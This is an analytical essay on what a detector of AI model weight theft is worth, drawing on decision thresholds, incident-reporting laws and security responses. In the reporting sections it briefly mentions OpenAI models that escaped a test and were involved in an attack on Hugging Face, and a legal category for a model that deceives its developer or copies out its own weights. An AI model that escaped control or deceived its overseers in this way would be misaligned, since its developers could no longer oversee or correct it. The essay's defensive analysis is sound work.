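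Within the range, the detector is worth $6.5 million a year at a 5% prior and $56 million at 20%, where its value peaks. At 25% it is worth $22.5 million.

The security workshop poll discussed earlier suggested a prior between just under 3% and 13%, depending on how the risk is spread over American developers. The detector is worth nothing at the bottom of that range and about $33 million a year at the top. A developer therefore needs to estimate the prior, but not precisely. If the detector costs $5 million a year, for example, it is worth buying whether the prior is 8% or 13%.

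The limits also depend on which thefts the response can help with. In the earlier example, an alarm raised the probability of a theft by a top-tier state (OC5) only from 5% to 5.9%. If the emergency programme worked only against such states, and K and B stayed the same, an alarm would leave that probability far below 20%, so the detector would be worth nothing.

Doctors have used the same two limits for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) considers a doctor who can treat a patient, withhold treatment, or order a test first. It derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only between them. For the invented detector, the testing threshold is 3% and the test-treatment threshold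 is 28%.

These thresholds come from the treatment threshold and the test's likelihood ratios, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains for tuberculosis. The formulas in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* also include the cost of the test itself. If c is what the detector costs per year, they become:

testing threshold = (f × K + c) / (f × K + d × (B − K))

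test-treatment threshold = ((1 − f) × K − c) / ((1 − f) × K + (1 − d) × (B − K))

Setting c to zero gives the 3% and 28% thresholds again. If the detector costs $10 million a year, the range narrows to between 6% and 27%. At $56 million the two thresholds meet at 20%, and above that price the detector is not worth buying at any prior.

In medicine too, an informative test matters little if the decision is already clear. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, considers patients with typical angina, a chest pain linked to exertion. About 90% of them have coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises the probability to 98% and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would treat the patient either way, because they would start medical treatment at a probability well below 76%.

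Similarly, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, fever alone justifies treating a child where malaria is common and no test is available, because the disease can kill young children and effective treatment is fairly cheap. A rapid test is worth doing only if a negative result might persuade the clinician not to treat. Much the same applies to a developer facing a very large avertable loss, for whom detection is worth paying for only if a negative result might persuade it not to act.

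The comparison with medicine makes the thresholds for weight theft look more precise than they are. The exercise test detects about 70% of people with coronary disease and gives a false positive for about 15% of people without it. Researchers measured these rates by also giving patients a definitive test, an X-ray of the arteries. Nobody has a definitive test for weight theft, let alone one that has been applied to hundreds of developers.

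### Why error rates cannot rank detectors

*Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) applies a version of this calculation to computer security. Some researchers had compared detectors by looking for a low enough false-alarm rate. Others had plotted the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at each of a detector's settings and measured the area under the curve. Ulvila and Gaffney argued that neither measure was enough, because a detector's value also depends on the prior probability of an intrusion and the cost of mistakes.

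Their method uses a decision tree. The detector sounds or stays silent, the administrator responds or does not, and an intrusion either is or is not under way. A needless response costs one unit, and failing to respond to an intrusion costs C units. The administrator picks the cheaper action after each result, so the expected cost is:

expected cost = min{C × (1 − d) × p, (1 − f) × (1 − p)} + min{C × d × p, f × (1 − p)}

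The first "min" applies when the detector is silent and the second when it raises an alarm. In the running example, a needless response costs $200 million and a missed one costs $800 million, so C is 4. The detector reduces the expected cost of mistakes by the same $23 million, from $80 million a year to $57 million.

Ulvila and Gaffney applied the method to figures from a 1998 test sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, which simulated traffic at an Air Force base with 43 intrusion attempts among 660,000 network sessions in a day. They assumed that missing an intrusion cost 500 times as much as a needless response. For a detector modelled on one from Columbia University, the best setting caught 72% of intrusions and raised a false alarm in 0.015% of innocent sessions, with an expected cost of 0.009 units per session.

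Over a whole day with no detector and no response, the 43 intrusions would cost 21,500 units. The detector would catch about 31 of them and raise about 99 false alarms. Responding to every alarm would cut the day's cost to roughly 6,100 units, a saving of more than two-thirds, even though about three in four alarms would be false.

Responding to this detector's alarms was the best policy when the prior probability of intrusion was between about one in 15 million sessions and one in 140. Below that range the administrator should ignore alarms, and above it the administrator should treat every session as an intrusion. Ulvila and Gaffney also compared the Columbia-style detector with a weaker one that detected fewer intrusions at any given false-alarm rate. The better detector had no advantage above one in 140, because the administrator would respond to every session whichever detector was in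 use.

If one detector catches more thefts but also raises more false alarms than another, which of the two is more useful can change. A more sensitive alternative to the example detector catches 80% of thefts but raises a false alarm in 25% of years without a theft. Both detectors are hypothetical, and the response still costs $200 million.

| Prior and loss averted | Example detector (40%, 5%) | Sensitive detector (80%, 25%) |
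|---|---|---|
| 5%, $1,000 million | $6.5 million | 0 |
| 10%, $1,000 million | $23 million | $19 million |
| 20%, $1,000 million | $56 million | $88 million |
| 10%, $2,000 million | $63 million | $99 million |

An alarm from the sensitive detector is weaker evidence of theft, with a likelihood ratio of 3.2 compared with 8 for the other detector. The sensitive detector is still worth more when theft is more likely or a response could prevent a larger loss, because missing a theft then matters more than responding to a false alarm. The error rates alone are therefore not enough to choose between the two.

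A developer can use the same arithmetic to decide how sensitive to make its alarm. At a 10% prior and a B of $1,000 million, each extra percentage point of detection is worth $0.8 million a year and each extra point of false alarms costs $1.8 million. Sounding the alarm on weaker evidence therefore pays only if it adds more than 2.25 points of detection for every point of false alarms. If B is $2,000 million, that threshold falls to one point.

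Some of Ulvila and Gaffney's assumptions fit weight theft badly. They count an intrusion as detected only if the alarm comes before any damage, but a weight-theft alarm may come after the weights have been copied. They also assume that the response is immediate and works. And they took the 1998 detection curves as given, although they acknowledged that John McHugh had raised serious questions about how the evaluators constructed them. These are reasons to distrust the 0.009 figure, but they don't affect the argument that the comparison should include costs and priors.

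### Good's theorem

The example detector's value was sometimes zero but never negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has negative value. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the proof and its history. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

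According to Good's theorem, a lone decision-maker who can make a free observation before choosing never lowers their expected utility by making it. They raise it if some possible result would change their best choice. In symbols, where e is a result of the observation, a is an action and EU is expected utility:

Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

Each sum is over the possible results, and each "max" is over the available actions. The decision-maker picks the best action for each result on the left, but must pick one action for all results on the right. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who sees the result can still choose the same action every time.

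In the developer's case, responding yields +$23 million after an alarm and −$123 million after silence, weighted by how often each result occurs, for a total of −$100 million. Holding back yields zero in both cases. Without the detector, the developer must choose the same action either way, so it holds back and gets zero. With the detector, it can respond after an alarm and hold back after silence, which yields $23 million.

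The theorem is about averages, so true information can still lead to a worse result in a particular case. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 units of utility. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so they plan to stay in. They then learn, correctly, that it isn't raining, which raises the average for going out to 10. They go out, but it is windy, and they get 6 instead of 8. Similarly, a false alarm leaves the developer $200 million worse off that year than it would have been without the detector.

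Good's proof also depends on assumptions that a developer may not meet. One is that the observation is free. Ahmed and Salow explain in *Don't Look Now* that this rules out costs in time and lost opportunities as well as money, so no monitoring system qualifies.

The proof also assumes that the decision-maker revises the probabilities correctly and then chooses the best action. Suppose the avertable loss is only $300 million, so that the developer should ignore the alarm, but its managers would respond to every alarm anyway. The developer would then lose an average of $5 million a year by having the detector. A developer that expects its managers to overreact would have to train them or do without the alarm.

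The theorem holds only if making the observation does not alter the events that matter, which is why it covers a lone decision-maker. Competitors may change their behaviour in response to information-gathering, as *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* points out, and free information can then do harm.

Sometimes knowing a fact changes what an action is worth. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Learning who the villain is would be free, but it would spoil the novel. A developer would face a similar problem if seeing an alarm created a legal duty.

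Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception. A clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and a quick glance reveals the position only to within one place. You can buy a bet that the position is odd, or a bet that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar. If the hand is at 52, a glance tells you only that it is at 51, 52 or 53. Two of those are odd, so you buy the bet on odd and lose. You would buy the losing bet at every other position too, so you would do better not to look.

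The problem arises because different positions give overlapping evidence, and you cannot tell exactly which evidence you have received. Philosophers disagree about whether real glances work like this. An alarm avoids the problem because everyone can tell whether it sounded, but an analyst's vague feeling that the logs look wrong might not.

### Two mistakes about inconclusive evidence

A detector can be useful without proving anything, because people often act on chances much smaller than 47%. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* discusses patients who may have a blood clot in the lung but are allergic to the dye used in the definitive test. Many physicians say they would start blood-thinning treatment if the chance of a clot were as low as 5% to 10%, because leaving a clot untreated is so much worse than treating someone who doesn't have one. If the emergency programme's invented figures were right,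 a developer that waited for proof before acting would give up the $23 million a year.

The objection is correct for some responses. Falsely accusing a named rival of theft in public could do so much damage that a developer should be 90% sure before making the accusation. An alarm from the example detector cannot raise a 10% prior to 90%, so the detector is worthless for that decision. It is also worthless to a company whose board refuses to act without proof, even if the board is wrong to refuse. A developer should therefore find out, before buying a detector, whether the people who would receive its alarms are prepared to act on them.

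Good's theorem guarantees only that free evidence is worth at least zero. Monitoring isn't free, so the theorem doesn't support those who believe that any evidence is worth having. How much a detector changes the probability of theft is also a poor guide to its value. With an avertable loss of $5,000 million, the alarm still raises that probability from 10% to 47%, but the developer would have responded without it.

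A better argument for collecting evidence is that somebody may find a use for it later. Anthropic could not have discovered its own models' break-ins if it had deleted the old test records. A developer can account for this by estimating how likely a new use is and what it would be worth. A one in ten chance of finding another decision for which the evidence was worth $23 million would add $2.3 million to its value today. That could easily pay for storing old logs, but probably not for a team of analysts to watch them around the clock.

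## Notifying governments of a suspected theft

A confidential report to a government costs far less than the $200 million emergency programme, so a developer should be willing to send one on much weaker evidence. Suppose a report takes $2 million of lawyers' and security staff's time and averts $100 million of losses if thieves have the weights. With these invented sums, the action threshold is 2%. In the running example, the probability of theft is 6.6% even after a year without an alarm. Under the formula, the developer should therefore send a report every year, and the detector appears to be worthless for this decision.

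The $100 million depends on how the recipient responds, because a report averts losses only if the recipient does something it would not otherwise have done. A government that received the same letter every year would learn nothing from it and change nothing, but an alarm can give it a reason to act. Arnold and Llerena (2026), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that information is "only as valuable as the actions it informs".

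### What the recipients can do

An intelligence agency can search for the copy by intercepting messages or questioning informants, which a company usually has neither the means nor the legal right to do. It may also hold evidence that the developer lacks. Suppose that the agency sometimes picks up hints that a foreign group is running an American model. It gets such hints in 40% of years with a theft and 10% of years without one, a likelihood ratio of 4. An operation to find and disable the copy would cost $300 million and avert $500 million of losses, so its action threshold is 60%. (These figures are invented too.)

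The alarm alone puts the probability of theft at 47%, and the hints alone put it at 31%, so neither justifies the operation. If the two are independent, together they raise the probability to 78%, and the agency should go ahead.

In 10,000 such years, the developer would send 850 reports. The agency would act only in the 205 reporting years when it also had hints, and 160 of those years would include a theft. Its operations would gain $200 million in each of the 160 and waste $300 million in each of the other 45. The net gain is $18.5 billion, or about $22 million per report. Each report costs only $2 million, so reporting is worthwhile even though the agency would do nothing about three reports in four.

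A useful report includes the evidence behind the developer's estimate and says where that evidence came from. Otherwise, if the agency had already shared hints with the developer, it might count them twice.

Other developers can check whether the same intruder is in their networks. Suppose a search costs $1 million and averts $20 million in harm if the intruder is there, so it is worthwhile when the chance of that is above 5%. Suppose also that a thief who robs one developer has a 25% chance of being inside the next. Before the report, the second developer would put the chance of finding the intruder at 2.5% (10% × 25%) and would not search. The report raises that chance to about 12%, which makes the search worthwhile. But the second developer needs to know what to look for, such as the intruder's tools or the accounts they used.

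Hospitals, banks and power companies could fix known software flaws sooner if the model that may have been stolen was good at hacking. They would have to do most of this work eventually, so doing it early is reasonable even if theft is unlikely. A government could also act against a country it suspects, but a mistaken accusation or retaliation would do much more harm than early repairs.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved no known theft of weights, but it shows how evidence can be split between organisations. Hugging Face could examine the damage, while OpenAI, whose models had escaped from a test, could better explain where the intruder came from.

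### Which laws require a report

Most of the $22 million benefits people other than the developer, which pays for the report and bears any embarrassment. A developer that counted only its own gains might therefore keep quiet, and this is a good reason to make reporting compulsory. The main rules differ on whether a suspicion is enough and whether anyone must already have suffered harm:

| Rule | Does suspicion suffice? | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
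|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not | Yes, death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, a "reasonable belief" | Yes, as in California | 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, a "reasonable belief" | Yes, as in California | 72 hours | Signed in July 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably | Probably not | 5 days after becoming aware | Voluntary, but backed by an enforceable law |
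| US securities rule | Only if the company judges the incident material | No | 4 business days after that judgement | In force |

*California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition includes unauthorised access to model weights and their exfiltration, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". A developer could therefore have proof that a thief had copied a leading model in full and still have no duty to report it.

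Two of the other three categories also require actual harm. The third covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. That might include a model copying out its own weights, but not a theft by a human.

Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury have a shorter deadline of 24 hours, but only if they already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If thieves took a model that could help make a biological weapon and nobody had yet been harmed, the 24-hour rule would not apply either.

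New York and Illinois use the same definition. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that it has. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same test in the Illinois law. A developer in either state may therefore have to report an incident it cannot prove, but only if it reasonably believes the incident caused a death or injury.

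New York's rule was originally broader. According to the National Law Review, the version the governor signed in December 2025 covered theft of model weights if it gave "demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. The 2026 amendment replaced that wording with California's definition.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering inconclusive evidence of theft. In the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights, within five days of becoming aware of their model's involvement. The deadline also applies if they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model and the breach are causally linked. Read literally, this covers doubt about the link but not about whether a breach occurred. However, the Code defines exfiltration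 as unauthorised "access or transfer", so good evidence that an intruder reached the stored weights should be enough, even if nobody knows whether the intruder took a copy.

It is also slightly unclear whether harm must have occurred. The AI Act, the law behind the Code, defines a serious incident by consequences such as death or serious damage to property, and its definitions override the Code's. A developer's lawyers could therefore argue that a theft with no known harm is not yet a serious incident. But the Code's separate deadline for exfiltration would then have little purpose, so the broader reading, in which a theft counts even before any harm is known, seems more natural. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves unanswered.

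The Code is voluntary, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. But the AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and following the Code is an accepted way to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

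US securities law is meant to inform investors, so the reports it requires are public. A listed company must file a notice under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* adds that the company must decide this promptly and that the notice covers "reasonably likely" effects as well as actual ones. The rule now matters to Anthropic, which has filed for a stock market listing (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, October 2026). An alarm with a 47% probability of theft would not by itself start the four-day deadline, but a company that expected huge losses from a theft might find it hard to call the alarm immaterial.

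This rule could change. Financial trade groups petitioned the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about it in May 2025. In April 2026, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asked the SEC to abolish a related rule on cybersecurity disclosures. A news search in December 2026 found no repeal of Item 1.05.

### How the rules change the detector's value

If the alarm sounds and there is no known victim, the three state laws add nothing to the value of the example detector, because the developer has no duty to report with or without the alarm. The detector can affect that duty only after an injury. For example, if police link a death to a model running on a criminal's computers, an old alarm might give the developer a reasonable belief that the model was a stolen copy of its own. A report would come too late to prevent the death, but it could still help to find other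 copies.

Arnold and Llerena argue that a law of this kind gives governments and the public little information they would not already have. They want developers to report model theft even if it has caused no harm. They apply similar reasoning to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed voluntarily and may have had no legal duty to disclose. Deciding whether the deception category applied would require knowing whether the models had deceived OpenAI and whether the attack demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. In their view, the purpose of reporting is to help answer such questions, so the law should not require the answers before a report is made.

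This is convincing for weight theft, where the developer may never learn what the thief did with the copy. Without the harm condition, an alarm could trigger a report in New York and Illinois, because a reasonable belief that thieves had taken the weights would be enough. California would have to change its discovery condition as well, because its 15 days start when the developer *discovers* an incident, and a developer could plausibly claim that an inconclusive detector never leads to a discovery.

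Even "reasonable belief" is hard to apply, because neither New York nor Illinois attaches a percentage to it. If a court took it to mean "more likely than not", an alarm from the example detector would create a duty to notify only if the prior probability of theft was above about 11%. At the assumed prior of 10%, an alarm raises the probability to 47%, just below the 50% threshold. The duty would therefore depend on the developer's own estimate of the prior, which outsiders would struggle to check.

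On the broader reading of the EU's rule, an alarm leads to a report to the Commission. If the Commission passed each report to an agency like the one in the example, the reports would be worth about $1.85 million a year to the public ($22 million times the 8.5% chance of an alarm). They would cost the developer about $170,000 a year.

A duty to make each alarm public could have the opposite effect. The detector is worth $23 million a year to the developer because it guides the emergency programme, and the alarm sounds in 8.5% of years. If each alarm led to a disclosure that cost the developer more than about $270 million in lost customers and other damage, the developer would be better off without the detector. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because the alarm itself would create a costly duty. The actual securities rule is milder because it lets the company use its judgement.

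The deadlines also limit what a report can achieve. If checks like those in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* slowed a leak to 200 days, any of the deadlines would leave time to interrupt it. An unchecked leak that took a day would end before even a 72-hour deadline, and a report filed then could only help people find the copy and limit the damage.

### The costs of reporting on suspicion

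More than half of the example detector's alarms are false, so a government would receive more mistaken reports than correct ones. But if five developers each had such a detector, together they would send only about two reports every five years. An agency could investigate all of them, although its analysts would have to put other work aside. A government is more likely to receive many weak reports if developers have to pass on every suspicious log entry, rather than only alarms that their own staff have already examined.

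Developers may also fear that a report will be used against them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a reporting template in which the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. All three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A report that put the probability of theft at 47% and explained why should fit the exception. Publicly claiming after the same alarm that the weights were certainly safe would be harder to defend.

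Investors and customers might react badly to news of a suspected theft, and with an inconclusive detector the company could never prove that the alarm was false. According to the risk consultancy RANE, the trade groups also object in their petition to the SEC that companies may have to disclose ongoing incidents and reveal information that criminals can exploit. A thief who read about a suspected weight theft could hide the copy or destroy evidence.

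Reports avoid much of this as long as they stay confidential. California, New York and Illinois exempt reports of critical safety incidents from their public-records laws. But an inconclusive detector is most likely to prompt reports of suspected thefts that have injured nobody. Such a suspected theft is not a critical safety incident, so a developer that reported one voluntarily could not count on the exemption and might have to rely on other protections, such as those for trade secrets.

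Secrecy also has a drawback if the report stays with an agency that can do little about it. California's emergency services office is not equipped to look for a stolen model in a foreign data centre. Arnold and Llerena warn that society would then bear the burden of reporting without getting most of the benefit, and want reports to reach federal officials. All three states allow their agencies to pass incident reports to other government bodies. California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety before they do. Each additional recipient may have useful evidence but may also leak the news, so it makes sense to begin with whoever is most likely to act.

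The other way to reduce the burden is to report in stages. The Code of Practice requires an initial report, updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Signatories note which facts they do not yet have. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, so a case can close even if nobody learns whether the weights were stolen. However, act legal points out that the Commission's template has no clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. An official might therefore mistake an early suspicion for a settled finding.

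Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice first when a full report would interfere with the response, and giving more detail once the incident is over or if officials ask for it. Suppose a short notice costs $200,000 and the agency requests the full $2 million report only when it has hints of its own. Over the same 10,000 years, the 850 notices and 205 full reports would cost $580 million, compared with $1.7 billion for 850 full reports. The agency would carry out the same operations, as long as the notice had enough detail to match with its hints.

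Companies already revise their public notices in a similar way. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to the securities rule, cites River Financial Corp, which filed a notice in June 2026 and then amended it three times. The guide also describes a voluntary notice under Item 8.01 of the same form for incidents that a company has not judged material. Both kinds of notice are public, so they suit a later stage than the first hours after an alarm.

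New York may be able to close part of the gap without passing another law. Its current law allows the new AI office to consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency, and a confidential notice of suspected weight theft would seem to qualify. Developers could also make their own voluntary reporting enforceable by promising in their safety frameworks to notify a particular agency within five days of an alarm. New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish these frameworks, and can fine them up to $1 million for a first failure to follow them.

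## Tightening safeguards on an unproven suspicion

While officials study a report, the developer can change its own security. The hypothetical $200 million emergency programme grouped together all such changes, which serve different purposes. Some interrupt a theft that is still under way, some protect the next model, and some limit the harm a thief can do with a copy. The developer can't tell from an alarm whether the whole file has already been taken, so it has to ask what each measure would still achieve if it had been.

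| Purpose | Typical measures | Benefit if the thief already has the whole file |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt the theft | Cut outbound capacity, replace passwords and keys, rebuild compromised systems | None for the stolen model |
| Protect the next model | Keep those changes in place, give fewer people access to weights | Full |
| Limit the harm | Help defenders fix software flaws, restrict other tools the thief needs | Partial, and shrinking with time |

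### What helps after the file has gone

A developer can cut outbound capacity gradually. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* suggests starting with the suspected users or machines and lowering how much output those users may receive or those machines may send. If a machine keeps producing suspicious replies, the developer isolates and examines it. Staff also talk to the suspected users, who may have an innocent explanation. If alarms on separate systems seem connected, an incident-response team takes over.

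Cutting a suspect server's outbound traffic by 90% makes the rest of the file take ten times as long to leave, and the cut is easy to reverse. The developer can use the extra time to investigate, which may raise or lower the 47% enough to settle whether a more disruptive step is worthwhile. It should save its logs before rebuilding any machine, because a rebuild can erase evidence.

Outbound limits do little against a thief who has copied an encrypted backup from a storage service elsewhere. The thief then needs only the key, which is small enough to pass through almost any limit. If the key has not yet leaked, the developer can still protect the model by destroying every copy of the key. Re-encrypting its own backups with a new key is not enough, because the old key would still decrypt the thief's copy.

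Once the thief has both the file and any key needed to open it, interrupting the theft can no longer protect that model. Harm reduction can still help, though it has received less attention. RAND calls planning for the aftermath of a theft important but leaves it outside its study.

The developer has one advantage, which is access to the same model as the thief. According to *AI 2027 Tracker*, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the makers. If a thief took a model like that, its developer could search widely used software for the same flaws and warn the makers first. But the thief would still choose the targets, and many organisations are slow to install fixes.

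Fixing flaws is also useful if nobody stole the weights, because other hackers would have found some of them. Call this benefit S. Only the rest of the cost has to pay for itself through the chance of a theft:

action threshold = (K − S) / B

Suppose a repair campaign costs $50 million, prevents $40 million of damage from other hackers, and prevents a further $200 million if thieves have the weights. With these invented figures, the campaign is worth running if the probability of theft is above 5%. That threshold would be 25% if the campaign did nothing against other hackers. The developer should therefore run it even after a year without an alarm, when the probability of theft is 6.6%.

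Restricting complementary tools means denying the thief something else they need to do damage with the model. Cloud companies could check more carefully who rents large amounts of computing power, and sellers of synthetic DNA could screen orders more strictly. This would hinder a criminal group much more than a state with its own chips and laboratories. It also requires other companies to accept costs because of an alarm that is probably false.

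### Limits on the developer's own service

After an alarm, a developer may want to tighten its own service by allowing fewer queries per customer or refusing more requests. These limits would not affect a thief who runs a copy on other machines, but they would restrict honest customers, even when the alarm was false.

Tightening safeguards can still help if the thief needs the service to get the weights out. Someone who hides pieces of the weights in the model's replies needs an outside accomplice to collect them, so limiting each customer's use slows the leak. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* also recommends blocking any reply that does not match an incoming request, and checking identities so that one person cannot open hundreds of accounts.

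Distillers also need access to the developer's service. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes large campaigns by six China-based companies to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. A developer can make distillation harder by capping queries and withholding the model's probabilities for possible next words. The caps might also hinder someone who holds stolen weights and wants to improve them by distilling the developer's newer model.

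The right response therefore depends on which alarm sounded. Suspicious replies or bursts of queries are a reason to limit the service, but if the alarm was a strange entry in a backup server's log, the developer would do better to inspect that server than to limit the service.

### How much of the file is left

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* distinguishes leaks by their speed. A fast leak ends before people can intervene. For example, 10,000 compromised servers could leak a one-terabyte model by sending only 100 megabytes each. An intermediate leak lasts days or weeks, so a security team has a chance to stop it. A slow leak lasts months or years, and the model may be outdated before the last piece arrives.

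Only an automatic cut-off could interrupt a fast leak, and it would act before anyone had checked whether the alarm was real. A developer could accept this if false alarms came once in 20 years, but not if they came every day.

The paper's check on replies, described earlier, aims to slow leaks down, which also limits the total a thief can have taken. If the check holds a leak to 0.5% of 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic, the thief gets at most 5 gigabytes a day. If investigators find that the intruder has controlled the server for 30 days, at most 15% of a one-terabyte file has left by that route.

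The alarm's timing affects B, the loss the response can still avert. Suppose a leak takes six months, and the finished copy would then do $1,000 million of harm, spread evenly over the year before newer models overtake it. The $200 million emergency programme prevents all the harm if it begins in time to stop the leak, and 60% of the harm still to come if it begins later. These figures are invented. The example detector's error rates and 10% prior, also invented, stay the same. The last column shows what the detector would be worth if all its alarms came at that point.

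| When the alarm sounds | Loss averted (B) | Action threshold | Respond at 47%? | Detector's yearly value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In time to stop the leak | $1,000 million | 20% | Yes | $23 million |
| Just after the last piece leaves | $600 million | 33% | Yes | $7 million |
| 3 months later | $450 million | 44% | Yes, narrowly | $1 million |
| 6 months later | $300 million | 67% | No | 0 |
| 9 months later | $150 million | None, as B is below the cost | No | 0 |

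The developer should ignore an alarm that comes more than about three and a half months after the thief has the whole file, but in practice it may not know how late an alarm is. If half of its alarms came in time, a quarter just after the last piece left and a quarter six months later, and it could not tell them apart, responding to all of them would be worth $12 million a year. That is about half the value in the original calculation, which assumed the same error rates.

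In the table, an incomplete file counts as worthless. This is probably too optimistic near the end of a leak, when a thief might repair the missing parts with some more training. A thief who compresses the weights would also have less to move.

The assumed year of harm could be too long or too short. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that China has embraced open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and that researchers say this is closing the capability gap with the United States. If so, a stolen American model would lose its commercial advantage sooner, but it would still be useful to someone who wants to do harm.

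### The theft in AI 2027

The most detailed public account of a response to weight theft is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), which Dean's security forecast supports. In its February 2027 chapter, Chinese agents steal a model called Agent-2 from an invented American company, OpenBrain. They use an insider's credentials to take 4% of the weights from each of 25 servers. They copy out each piece, about 100 gigabytes, within five minutes and finish in less than two hours.

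An AI system that watches OpenBrain's traffic notices an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. Nobody recovers the weights. The government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, whose first task is to prevent another theft. The president also orders cyberattacks on the Chinese project, but they do no serious immediate damage, so the response mostly protects later models.

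The scenario gives some idea of how much outbound limits would hinder research. Closing every fast connection out of the data centres would be the simplest reliable protection, but it would make large file transfers impractical. OpenBrain instead shuts most external connections, keeps the links between the data centres that train its models, and adds monitoring and another layer of encryption. By May 2027 its newest model fills about 10 terabytes, and a similar theft would take more than three months. In the scenario, these limits hinder research fairly little, but they probably would not stop a top-priority state operation on their own.

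OpenBrain would face a harder decision with an inconclusive detector than it does in the story, where the signs of a state operation are "unmistakable" and nobody has to decide whether to spend money on a 47% chance. In the supplement, Dean expects the US government to learn of the theft within a month, although the workshop poll described earlier put the chance slightly below half.

By early December 2026, two months before the scenario's date for the theft, no theft of a frontier model's weights had become public. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, found that AI was progressing at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. The forecasting group FutureSearch notes that two of the scenario's authors shifted towards later dates during 2025 but back towards earlier ones in early 2026. *AI 2027 Tracker*, which compares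 53 of the predictions with events, found that most capability predictions were running late, while those about safety, security and governance were doing better.

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) also includes a cyberattack led by AI that steals a closed model's complete weights. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Anthropic was already limiting outbound traffic by May 2025. It did so without a theft, whereas the fictional OpenBrain tightens its limits only after a disaster.

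### Measures to adopt whatever the detector shows

A standing policy is a response that the developer adopts whether or not the alarm sounds, which leaves the detector nothing to decide.

For measures that protect the next model, the relevant probability is that of a future theft. Suppose thieves have a 40% chance of taking the next model if they took this one, because they know the way in, and a 7% chance if nobody did. With these invented figures, the chance of losing the next model is about 23% after an alarm and 9% after a year of silence. The alarm matters only for measures with a threshold between those two numbers:

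| Measure (invented sums) | Cost | Loss averted if a thief would otherwise succeed | Action threshold | When to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap outbound traffic | $20 million | $400 million | 5% | Always |
| Rebuild the training systems | $60 million | $400 million | 15% | After an alarm |
| Close every fast connection | $200 million | $500 million | 40% | Never |

Of the three, only the rebuild gives the detector any value, about $2.6 million a year. This is much less than the $23 million from the emergency programme, mainly because an alarm about this year's model is weaker evidence about next year's.

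Restricting access to weights is another good candidate for a standing policy. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require flexible permission to read the full weights, so developers can offer interfaces that make the weights harder to copy. In Nevo's illustration, cutting the number of people with full access from 50 to ten would lower the chance that at least one of them steals the weights from 64% to 18%.

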